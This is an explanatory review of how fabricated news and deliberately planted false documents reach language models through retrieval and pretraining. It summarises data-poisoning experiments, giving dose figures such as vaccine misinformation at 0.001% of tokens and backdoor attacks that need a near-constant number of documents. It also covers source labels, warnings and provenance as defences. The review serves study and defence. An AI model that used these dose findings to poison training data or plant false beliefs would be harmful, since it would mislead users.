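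Both large audits would have accepted this reference because the preprint existed and had a valid DOI. A title check would have worked better on the preprint's own references. Three of the nine have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before anyone had invented the disease. Zhao and colleagues note that references to real works that do not support the claim are more common than invented ones and harder to detect. This case is even harder to detect because the cited preprint does support the claim but is itself false.

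The article had been online for 488 days when Cureus retracted it, after Nature had asked about it. The second preprint, credited to three invented authors (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), stayed online for 704 days before the preprint server withdrew it as "fabricated and non-authentic". Regular web crawls could have copied both many times.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the Cureus paper made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. This is plausible, since a search would now return a journal article as well as preprints and blog posts. In her interview, she does not compare chatbot answers from before and after the paper was published.

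### Search results or training data?

The answers from April 2024 are good evidence about retrieval. At the end of that month, the first blog post had been online for 45 days and the first preprint for four. Developers usually take months to collect text, train a model and test it before release, but a chatbot that searches the web could have found the posts as soon as a search engine listed them. The second preprint, with its made-up individuals and Sideshow Bob, did not yet exist, so its warnings were not available to the chatbots.

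Some answers may have been based more on the question than on any document. A question that names a disease implies that the disease exists, and almost any obscure condition could be called intriguing and relatively rare. The name "bixonimania" does not suggest blue light, so Gemini's mention of blue light is stronger evidence that it had found the planted text, unless the question had already mentioned blue light.

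Pretraining could have played a part later. Smithsonian magazine reports that ChatGPT might still have suggested the disease in 2025, and by then developers could have trained new models on the preprints or the Cureus article. But chatbots could still search the web, and Osmanovic Thunström mentions both Common Crawl and live internet access as ways the disease could have reached their answers. Several chatbots gave corrected answers after Nature's report, which also fits retrieval, since a search would have found the news coverage without new training.

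A better test of pretraining would turn off web search and ask several models what bixonimania is, without mentioning eyes or screens. Some models should have training text that ends before March 2024, and others should have text that ends later. The test should also ask about made-up diseases that nobody has published, to measure how often a model describes an invented disease as if it were real. If only the later models linked bixonimania to blue light, they would almost certainly have learned it in training. The best models to test are those whose training text ends between May 2024 and early 2026, because newer collections also contain many articles that call the disease a hoax. The result still would not show how many copies of the false claim a model needs in its training text to learn it, which researchers can measure only by controlling the false documents in that text.

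## Experiments that train models on false documents

To learn how much false text a model can absorb, researchers add known amounts of false documents to its training text and compare it with a model trained on true or neutral text. The amount added, called the dose, can be measured as the number of false documents per claim or as their share of all the training text. The same dose can be large by one measure and tiny by the other.

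### How repetition becomes recall

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed pretraining a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon, into the ordinary text. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or reworded. The researchers tracked the probability the model gave the right words in test sentences.

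Each encounter raised that probability almost at once, and it then sank as the model trained on other text. Chang and colleagues measured how much of the gain survived, using the logarithm of the probability:

fraction retained = (value now − value before the first encounter) ÷ (peak after the last encounter − value before the first encounter)

The fraction of the gain that the model retained fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the peak doubled, so forgetting was fast at first and slow later. Gains add up only if the model sees the fact again before the last gain has disappeared. Chang and colleagues infer that a model will never learn a fact that appears at intervals longer than some threshold, however long it trains.

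Identical copies produced larger gains than reworded ones, but the model forgot them faster, and the two ended up about level. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which used invented biographies, found that models need some variety in wording and order before they can use a fact flexibly. A false quotation can be repeated in both ways, since some sites copy the whole story and others write their own story around the quotation. *FictionalQA* (2025) contains realistic documents about fictional subjects, in several styles found on the web, and these are closer to news than the Mars passages are.

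Models' recall of real facts also depends on repetition. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and over 55% when there were about 10,000. These counts overstate the number of useful documents, because only a third of those in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

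Kandpal and colleagues then deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a smaller model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on those that had few. Some of BLOOM's correct answers on rare facts may therefore have depended little on the few documents that stated them.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied the number of copies directly. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted texts, including made-up biographies, up to 256 times each. Models memorised a text better when it appeared more often relative to the size of the collection, so the same number of copies had less effect in the larger one. Models could also forget text that appeared early in training and was not repeated later.

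### False claims with no true rivals

When a newspaper gets a famous person's birthplace wrong, the correct one usually appears in many other documents in a model's training data. An invented person has no true biography, so every document about that person supports the invention until someone exposes it. A false quotation attributed to a real person falls between these cases. There was plenty of accurate text by and about Scott Shambaugh, the programmer misquoted in Ars Technica, but none of it addressed whether he had said those words until he denied it.

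To test how true and false text compete, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability shared among the candidate answers. When the errors varied at random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors all followed one false rule, the model gave it 48.8%, and so did not favor the correct solution. In a separate test with another kind of false rule, the correct solution got 55.6%, so a model can still favor correct solutions when the errors are consistent.

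Random errors are also weaker because they differ from one another. If ten documents give the right figure and ten others give ten different wrong figures, the right one is still the most common. In Krestnikov's experiment, the correct solution was preferred to a single wrong one in 87% of comparisons, even though it held only 59% of the total probability. Scattered newsroom errors are probably weakened in much the same way, while the copies of a syndicated quotation all agree. Krestnikov's models were tiny and the subject was mathematics, so the comparison with news is only suggestive.

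In most experiments, the false documents contradict well-known facts that the models have already learned correctly. The false text has to override that knowledge, so these experiments probably overstate how much false text is needed to teach a model about an invented person.

### Eight models and a guessing game

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, further trained eight models on statements about capital cities. One version of each model was trained on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and a matched version was trained on true statements in the same positions. In the main comparison, they added 1,000 statements for each targeted country and repeated the training with five random seeds.

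The first direct test used unfinished sentences about each country's capital. After training on false documents, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. This test compares only two cities, so it does not measure how often a model would write the false one unprompted.

Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether the models would use the false fact in a decision. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the seven answers. Four of the questions name one of the two capitals but not the other, so one wrong answer cannot make the rule pick the false capital.

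| Model (parameters) | False answers when asked directly | False choices in the game, after true and false training | Correct choices in the game, after true and false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 100.0% | 6.9% and 21.3% | 56.5% and 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 100.0% | 1.6% and 5.6% | 88.7% and 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 97.2% | 1.8% and 4.9% | 91.4% and 87.6% |
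| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 96.4% | 2.4% and 6.8% | 84.7% and 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 99.4% | 1.1% and 2.8% | 95.8% and 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 98.6% | 3.1% and 13.4% | 88.1% and 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 99.6% | 0.3% and 2.7% | 99.4% and 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear (48 billion) | 95.8% | 2.6% and 6.4% | 84.2% and 78.9% |

False training increased false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game's tolerance for a wrong answer explains only part of the gap between the two tests. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model chose the false side on 42.4% of boards after false training, compared with 27% to 29% after true training. The gap probably also exists because the direct test closely resembles the training sentences, while the game never appeared in training.

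Counting only the false choices also understates the damage, because training on false documents made the models pick other wrong cities as well. Gemma 2's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its false choices rose by only 10. A model that answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin can choose a third city.

A model could also answer a direct question correctly and still make a bad decision. When trained on 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests. It picked the false capital on 63 boards where its truthfully trained counterpart picked the true one, and 26 of those boards were among these 15 cases. Two truthfully trained versions differed in this way on only three boards on average.

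Tian and Rizoiu also tried to undo the effects of false training. In one study, false statements had replaced the true ones in the training data. After corrective training on the true statements, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below chance. A model with no false training scored 88.4% in the game after the same corrective training. In another study, the false statements had been added alongside true ones, as they would be in news about a well-known subject, and the model scored 82.7% in the game after correction. Both results come from one small model with three runs each, and several of the other models tested could not play the game well enough for a fair comparison.

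### False posts about the Australian bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used misinformation that had actually circulated. Facebook posts in January 2020 claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, many for lesser matters, and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the false posts, mixed into 256,000 tokens of training text. The main text and the appendix give different versions of the model, but the appendix's detailed description lists Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They did three runs per condition and, in each run, gave the model 12 requests for summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires.

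| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 requests did not mention arson, but they produced 13 of the 15 false answers. The three runs trained on false posts gave five, two and eight false answers, while no other run gave more than one.

Only seven of the 15 answers repeated the figure 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for the original number would have missed more than half of the answers. A test for fabricated quotations would have the same problem, because a model could fail to reproduce the exact words and still attribute the opinion to the person.

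In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, led to false claims of arrests in 7 of 12 answers. Passages that gave the false number but described the legal action correctly led to no such claims.

Training on corrected posts prevented most claims of arrests but did not teach the model the right figures. It gave a wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, compared with 17 for the model trained on the false posts and 2 for the one trained on neutral text. When a prompt explained the difference between arrests, charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on false posts claimed arrests, though some still got the numbers wrong.

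### From half the text to a thousandth of a percent

The false posts made up 1.76% of the tokens in the bushfire experiment. In the capitals experiment, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens for the two smallest models. Their training data also included 465 true statements about each country. Adding 500 false ones produced false answers to 54.5% of direct questions, and adding 1,000 produced 100%. Larger models gave false answers after training on fewer false statements. In single runs with 128 false statements per fact, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 gave false answers every time.

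Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of false examples more systematically. They further pretrained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 facts, written in the style of news, encyclopedias, forums, academic writing and social media. A false example might say that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck.

| False share of the training text | False answers |
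|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The abstract gives the figure of more than 55% whenever at least half the text is false, but the detailed results reach it only when 90% is false. Roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither the true version nor the false one. When half the text was false, about 36% to 51% of the other answers were false, which is reasonably close to Tian and Rizoiu's 54.5% for a similar balance of true and false statements. In both experiments, intensive training on a few facts moved the answers towards the proportions in the new text, despite what the models had learned before.

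Early in training on wholly false text, the models also produced fluent but wrong explanations for their new answers, such as that helium has four protons. Later in training, the explanations broke down into repetition, but the false answers remained.

These results support the view that occasional errors about well-known facts do little harm. The models mostly answer correctly if 90% of the documents on a subject are right. The proportion of correct documents is surely much higher for a fact such as the capital of France, but it starts at zero for an invented person.

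*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found an effect at a far smaller dose of false text. The researchers altered The Pile, a large public training set that includes medical literature. According to TechSpot, they had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles, at first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text on a topic, and then lowered the dose in steps. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that harmful output rose by 4.8% at the lowest dose, which replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation.

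One million tokens is still about 2,000 articles of 500 tokens each, all on one subject. That amounts to a campaign, and it is more than any single incident described above produced. But accurate text about vaccines must have greatly outnumbered the false articles, and it still did not fully protect the model. The false articles may have made specific claims that few accurate documents addressed. Scores on standard tests did not change, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed a problem.

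### Dilution or repetition?

These experiments can be read as reassuring, because a false quotation is a few dozen words among trillions of tokens, and a model will forget it long before it is trained on another copy. But syndication makes many copies and upweighting repeats each one several times during training, which could provide the repetition that learning needs.

Filtering removes some false text before training begins. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that about 72% of the text on web pages that was not written by the site's owner survived extraction from the page. About 5.5% of that survived the later filters, or 4% overall. A news article is the main text of its page and usually well written, so it is probably more likely to survive.

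Suppose, for illustration, that 50 websites carry the same agency story with a false quotation. How often a model trains on the quotation depends heavily on deduplication. If one copy remains in the general crawl, a model trained on a mixture like GPT-3's would train on it 0.44 times on average. If that copy is instead in a dataset that the mixture samples more heavily, the average is 2.9. If all 50 copies remain in that dataset, the model would train on the quotation about 145 times.

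| Text | Dose per claim | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Invented subjects (Chang and colleagues) | 1 or 10 encounters | About 1 in 205,000 sequences per repeated passage |
| Inserted texts (Wei and colleagues) | Up to 256 copies | 0.08% or 0.016%, all texts together |
| False capitals, two smallest models (Tian and Rizoiu) | 1,000 statements, read three times | 35%, all countries together |
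| Bushfire posts (Tian and Rizoiu) | 100 passages | 1.76% |
| False general knowledge (Churina and colleagues) | Roughly 90 to 900 examples | 10% to 100% |
| Vaccine misinformation (Alber and colleagues) | About 2,000 articles on one topic | 0.001% |
| One syndicated quotation (illustration) | 0.44 to 145 encounters | At most 0.00000004% |

The last row assumes a 45-token quotation, the average length of a bushfire passage, and 15 trillion training tokens, the amount Wei and colleagues give for Llama 3. In the most favourable case, the model is trained on the quotation somewhat more often than the bushfire model was on its false passages, but the quotation's share of the text is still 40 million times smaller.

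Wei and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. A model that encounters a text 145 times in 15 trillion tokens sees it about once every 100 billion tokens, as rarely as a text inserted once into their smaller collection. It would have to encounter the text about 38,000 times to match the frequency of their most repeated texts. The better-supported reading is therefore that a single syndicated quotation is diluted in ordinary pretraining.

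That conclusion may not apply to every fabrication. Chang and colleagues found that models with 7 billion parameters learned more from each encounter than models with 1 billion, and leading models are much larger than either. Frequency may also not be the only factor. Krestnikov cites work by Souly and colleagues in which deliberate attacks on training data needed a nearly constant number of documents, whatever the size of the collection. Such attacks typically teach a model to respond to a special cue, and ordinary text rarely contradicts that lesson, just as it rarely contradicts a story about an invented person.

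An invented expert can also appear in more varied articles than a single quotation does. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", the supposed art therapist, appeared in the media more than 30 times within months. Many of those articles were on different subjects, so deduplication would keep them, and at 2.9 passes each they would give a model nearly 90 encounters with the name. In Kandpal and colleagues' data, 30 documents is near the bottom of the range, where extra documents made little difference. A model might still connect the name with art therapy when a user asks about Nicolaou, but it is less likely to mention the name unprompted.

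None of these experiments mixed real fabricated news into ordinary pretraining text at the rate at which outlets publish it. The bushfire study comes closest, because people really shared the posts, but it included them at far above any natural rate. Wei and colleagues' method could test this. It would require inserting known fabricated articles in realistic numbers, training a matching model without them, and asking both models about the people and quotations involved.

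Dilution offers the least protection in continued pretraining on news. If a developer updates a model with a billion tokens of recent articles that include three copies of a false quotation, the quotation appears about once every 330 million tokens, slightly more often than the most repeated texts in Wei and colleagues' smaller collection. The gains have far less chance to build up over three encounters than over 256, but these encounters come late in training, when little other text remains to make the model forget them.

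## Attaching the source to each training document

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) notes that training pipelines routinely discard a document's source, author and date. Developers could instead keep such information, usually the web address, and place it in front of the text, a technique called metadata conditioning. If models then learned less from sources that are often wrong, developers could keep doubtful text without treating it like everything else.

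### How a label enters training

The idea goes back at least to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers put codes for the source in front of each text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the best-known recent version, MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". Under MeCo, "URL: arstechnica.com" and a blank line would come before the text of an Ars Technica article.

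The model reads the label and the article together, but only its predictions of the article count towards the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

loss = −Σ log P(*x*ₜ | label, *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the article's token at position *t*, and the sum excludes the label's tokens. In early trials, Gao and colleagues found that also training the model to predict the labels made it slightly worse.

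The labels stay for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses ordinary text without them, because users do not put web addresses in front of their questions. A model that skipped this phase and had labels throughout training averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when the labels were missing, compared with 55.7% for a model that never had any.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simple formula for what a label changes. Without one, a model has to infer the source *f* from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over the possibilities:

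P(*x*ₜ | text so far) = Σ P(*x*ₜ | text so far, *f*) × P(*f* | text so far)

Suppose a passage has a 70% chance of coming from Wikipedia and a 30% chance of coming from Reddit, and the next word is "born" 60% of the time on Wikipedia and 10% of the time on Reddit. Without a source label, the predicted probability of "born" is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. With a Wikipedia label, it is 60%. The label removes uncertainty about the source, but the formula doesn't depend on whether the passage is true.

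Developers have begun to use such labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source in front of each training example. At first the developers trained the model to predict these labels too, but they later left them out of the loss. They say they added the labels to make training more efficient.

### What labels improve

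Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of text labelled by source. It averaged 56.7% on the ten tests, one percentage point more than the same model trained without labels. Without labels, the model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so labelling reduced the amount of training text needed by a third.

Only one of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, is about falsehoods. It measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the score was 35.2% without the labels and 38.5% with them. With at most 1,000 questions and one training run per model, chance could explain that difference. Popular myths are also a poor test case for invented interviews, since plenty of other text contradicts the myths.

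Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi published the first of two follow-ups in May 2025. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset filtered for educational value. They tried three labels: the full web address, the quality score, and a category for topic and format. One document in ten, spread throughout training, had no label.

The model with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's score at 100 billion. Quality scores and categories gave no clear benefit, and combining either of them with the address cancelled the gain. The benefit was also larger with longer prompts, though many questions to chatbots are short. With five worked examples before each test question, the model with web addresses averaged 47.8% and the ordinary one 46.7%. Without examples, the figures were 46.9% and 46.7%. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues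 (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, had found the same pattern in artificial languages, where labels helped with long prompts and could do harm with short ones.

Fan and colleagues also tried to reproduce MeCo and found no gain over ordinary training. They suggest that differences in the data, models and testing software might explain this.

The second follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), revised the result on quality scores. FineWeb-Edu's rounded scores have only three values, because the collection leaves out pages that score below 3. When the researchers gave the score in tenths of a point, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training.

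| Label in front of the text | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Domain only | 47.2% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, in tenths | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, in a model's own words | 47.3% |
| Five tokens with no meaning | 47.1% |

These differences are small, and a gain of half a point or a point can equal the effect of 40 billion tokens of training only because scores rise slowly late in training. The table shows that detailed labels work better than coarse ones, but it provides little evidence about accuracy, since the quality score measures how educational a page looks.

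### Grouping or trust

A web address could help a model by showing which sources are trustworthy, or just by showing which documents come from the same source. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing each domain with a random string, so that every page from Wikipedia, for example, had the same meaningless code. The average stayed at 56.7%. The site names therefore had no measurable effect, although a model could still learn that documents with a certain code are reliable.

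An experiment with topic labels gives better evidence that the gain comes from grouping documents. Gao and colleagues had a language model label each document with a two- or three-word description, such as "technology leader biography". The average was 56.6%, almost the same as with web addresses. Topic labels put a careful biography and an invented one in the same group, so trust in publishers can hardly explain the gain.

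Full addresses can also help a model predict a page's text, whether or not the source is reliable. The end of an address often summarises the page, and Fan and colleagues found signs that models copy words from it. News addresses often contain most of the headline, so the address of an article about an invented expert would also make that article's text easier to predict.

The name of a site does affect a model's answers when its address is placed in front of a question. Gao and colleagues gave their labelled model common-sense questions without worked examples. It scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Made-up addresses, such as "factquizmaster.com", also worked. A model can evidently respond to how a name sounds, so a site that has earned no reputation might benefit from a respectable-sounding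 name.

In a later experiment, *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles labelled with their address, country and continent. They asked questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which agency publishes the census. Naming the country in the prompt shifted a 3-billion-parameter model towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of pairs when the model had been trained with labels, compared with 21.4% when it had been trained without them. The labels helped the model connect a fact with the place where it holds. Both answers in each pair were true, so the experiment did not test whether labels help a model reject a false one.

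### Learning from a source's record

Two older studies are the usual evidence that models can learn which sources to rely on. The more direct one is *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023. The study used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Two random strings served as source labels.

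In the first stage of training, the model saw statements linking aliases to people, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement had one of two labels, the first for statements that were always right and the second for statements that were always wrong. If a statement with the first label linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" fitted Cleopatra. In the second stage, the model saw only statements about new aliases, with the same two labels and no questions. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases.

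The model answered in line with a new statement more often when the statement carried the reliable label. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, so the model must have applied what it had learned about the labels. The effect was small but held across 20 repetitions. It was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, and it weakened when the model processed more examples at each training step.

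When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on statements with a label it had never seen than on those with the reliable label. This does not fit a simple account based on trust, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain it, although the order reversed when they combined the two stages. They also stress that they used only toy data.

The other study concerns whether text is useful rather than whether it is true. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how many bits of knowledge each parameter stored. In one experiment, an eighth of the text came from biographies that the model saw 100 times each. The rest came from "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so the model saw each person less than once on average.

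The junk cut the model's capacity for the useful biographies by as much as a factor of 20. When the researchers put one special token in front of every useful biography, the reduction shrank to a factor of two. When the model also saw each of those biographies 300 times instead of 100, the reduction disappeared. The researchers compared the token to the domain name "wikipedia.org" and concluded that a model can learn by itself which domains are rich in knowledge.

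But the junk was no less true than the rest, only repeated less often, and when Allen-Zhu and Li used junk about 1,000 people, repeated constantly, it did no harm. This standard would count a false story that fifty sites copy as useful text and an accurate report that appears once as junk. The exact factors also may not apply to real collections. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that when a small source dense in facts is mixed with web text, what a model learns from it does not always grow smoothly.

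Models seem to learn news outlets' reputations even without labels. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process images and text have learned credibility estimates for outlets, and that these partly match a professional rating. How these estimates affect the way a model uses documents in a prompt is a separate question from what it learns in training.

### What a domain label cannot separate

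A domain label is the same for every article on the domain. Let *T* mean that an article is free of fabrication and *F* that it is not, and let *d* be the domain and *x* the text. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the article is sound are

P(*T* | *x*, *d*) ÷ P(*F* | *x*, *d*) = [P(*T* | *d*) ÷ P(*F* | *d*)] × [P(*x* | *T*, *d*) ÷ P(*x* | *F*, *d*)]

The first factor is the domain's record, which the label can supply. It is the same for all the domain's articles, so it cannot rank one above another. Any difference between them comes from the second factor, which is how much more likely the text would be in a sound article than in a fabricated one. Knowing the domain can help with the second factor if an article is unlike anything else on the site, but a fabrication in the site's usual style gives a value close to one.

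Suppose that 20 of a newspaper's 1,000 articles contain a fabrication, as do 200 of a blog's 1,000. If the text doesn't reveal which articles are fabricated, a model that had learned both records perfectly would treat every newspaper article as 98% likely to be sound and every blog post as 80% likely. Those estimates are right on average, but they rate the newspaper's 20 fabricated articles as more likely to be sound than the blog's 800 sound ones.

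Krasheninnikov and colleagues observed something close to this in a further experiment, in which the labels were not always right. When the labels were unrelated to accuracy, the model relied on whether each statement agreed with the questions and answers. When the labels were 95% reliable, the model learned more from false statements with the good label than from true statements with the bad one, even though the questions and answers contradicted the false statements.

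A source's reliability can also vary by subject. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes this as a core limitation of rating whole sources. A newspaper may report carefully on court cases but not on health, and its domain label reflects an average of its reporting on both.

Labels that vary within a domain, such as bylines, could help. Imagine that one contributor wrote 30 of the newspaper's 1,000 articles, including 15 of the 20 fabricated ones. With the byline as a label, that contributor's articles would be 50% likely to be sound and everyone else's 99.5%. The model would still need evidence that the 15 articles were false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues supplied evidence of this kind through questions and answers, but newspapers seldom do.

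Labels can also be too specific. A full web address identifies a single article, so as a label it has no track record for a model to learn from. New bylines have the same problem. The seven invented journalists in the Iranian campaign published about 14 articles each, and the operators could have replaced any name that acquired a bad record.

### Marking documents as false

A warning that a document is false should work without a track record, because a model can read the warning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested such warnings in *Believe It or Not* (October 2025). They had a language model write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, all supporting one false claim, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then trained Llama 3.3, a finished chat model with 70 billion parameters, on the mixture and measured how often its answers agreed with the claim.

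They used 24 false claims, ranging from plausible events, such as a golfer turning down a rival tour, to contradictions of basic science, such as a different law of gravity. In one version, every document opened with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, a longer notice also identified which parts were false.

The warnings weakened the model's acceptance of the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. More conspicuous wording, such as a notice that the document was fake and came from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Yet when researchers asked models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, they easily spotted the warnings and recognised the documents as false. Most fabricated news is plausible, like the claims for which the warnings failed.

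The training objective may explain the gap. The model is trained to predict the rest of each document, and learning the false claim improves its predictions regardless of the first line. Slocum and colleagues prevented learning completely in one case, by training the model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the claim was true. After training, the model did not give the false answer when the instruction was absent. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced learning but did not stop it.

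These findings are compatible with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Their bad label had previously appeared on wrong statements, whereas Slocum and colleagues' model could rely only on the meaning of the warnings. Slocum and colleagues also used a very large amount of text about a single claim, 20 million tokens, and trained on it after pretraining had finished. A warning might work better on one false article among many accurate ones. To test this, researchers could pretrain a model on data that includes warnings on articles other documents contradict, then add warnings to new false articles in its training data and ask it about their claims.

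Slocum and colleagues also replaced the invented people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removed them altogether, and neither change made a difference. This is the closest later check on whether a credible-looking source makes models more likely to absorb a claim, and it found no sign that it does. An invented NASA engineer may therefore have more influence on an editor than on a model in training. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken the effect on some tests.

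Labels can still affect when a model brings up what it has learned. Slocum and colleagues normally put a short neutral tag in front of each false document and excluded the tag from the loss. The model then mentioned the false claim less often in unrelated conversations, but still gave the false answer when asked about the subject.

### Provenance for single articles

Provenance is a record of where a document came from, who made it and how it was changed. Some of this information already exists for individual articles, though no single organisation supplies all of it.

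| Information | Who supplies it now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Author identity | Publishers, through bylines and page data; researchers, through ORCID identifiers | The author may not exist |
| Edit history | Wikipedia, for every change; web archives, for pages they revisit | Most news sites show only the latest version |
| Corrections and retractions | Publishers; for papers, also the Retraction Watch database | Somebody has to find the fault first |
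| Signed origin | Some publishers, camera makers and AI companies | Rare on written articles |

Many news pages contain hidden data in a shared format called schema.org, which has fields for the author, the publication date, the last change and any correction. Common Crawl's raw files preserve this data, but a pipeline discards it when extracting the main text. Keeping it would take little effort, but the publisher fills in the fields and nobody checks them, so a page by "Margaux Blanchard" would have named her as the author in the data as well as in the byline.

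Edit histories would show that an article had changed, though not always why. Wikipedia's history records who made each change and often includes a reason. For news, a developer can compare copies from different crawls. This would show that a quotation had disappeared, but not whether an editor removed it because it was false or to save space.

Corrections are the most useful of these records because they concern the accuracy of a particular article. They are most readily available for research papers. Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs for scholarly publishers, acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and made it freely available, so a developer can check a collection against a list of retracted papers. News has no comparable central list, so a developer would have to gather notices from each publisher.

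Even the scholarly list depends on publishers acting, which can take more than a year, as it did with the Cureus paper that mentioned bixonimania. When a notice exists, the results on warnings suggest that developers should delete the faulty article or train on the corrected version, because a model might learn the false claim almost as easily if they only added "retracted" to the front.

An automatic score could fill some of the gaps. *TRACE* (2025) describes a small model that rates the reliability of each article from its text. Its developers tested it on sources it had not been trained on, so it could not score well by memorising outlets. But like other classifiers that use only an article's text, it cannot check whether an interview took place. Ratings from a media-rating service have the opposite weakness. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*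 (2026) points out that the pipeline assigns such labels and that they are not properties of the text.

Cryptographic signatures are harder to fake. The main standard, C2PA, is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It stores the hash in a record that can also describe how the file was made and edited, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature against the publisher's certificate. If both match, the holder of the key signed exactly this file.

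Publishers have used C2PA mainly for photographs and video. For written news, a training pipeline would have to check the signature before extracting the text, because removing menus and advertisements changes the content so that it no longer matches the signature. The pipeline could then store the result of the check as a label on the document.

A valid signature proves who signed an article, but the signer can be mistaken or dishonest. Ars Technica could have signed its 13 February report with the false quotations in it, and the new owner of an old site can sign articles credited to invented experts. Signatures would help against a copycat site posing as the BBC, because the site would not have the BBC's key. They would not have stopped the column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", because the Port St. Joe Star did publish it.

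## Checking a claim against other sources

Labels, bylines and signatures describe where an article came from. To judge whether a claim in it is true, a developer can look for corroboration, which is support from sources that did not copy the claim from one another. Fact-checkers do this by hand. Researchers in a field called truth discovery have automated parts of it, mainly to build databases from websites that disagree.

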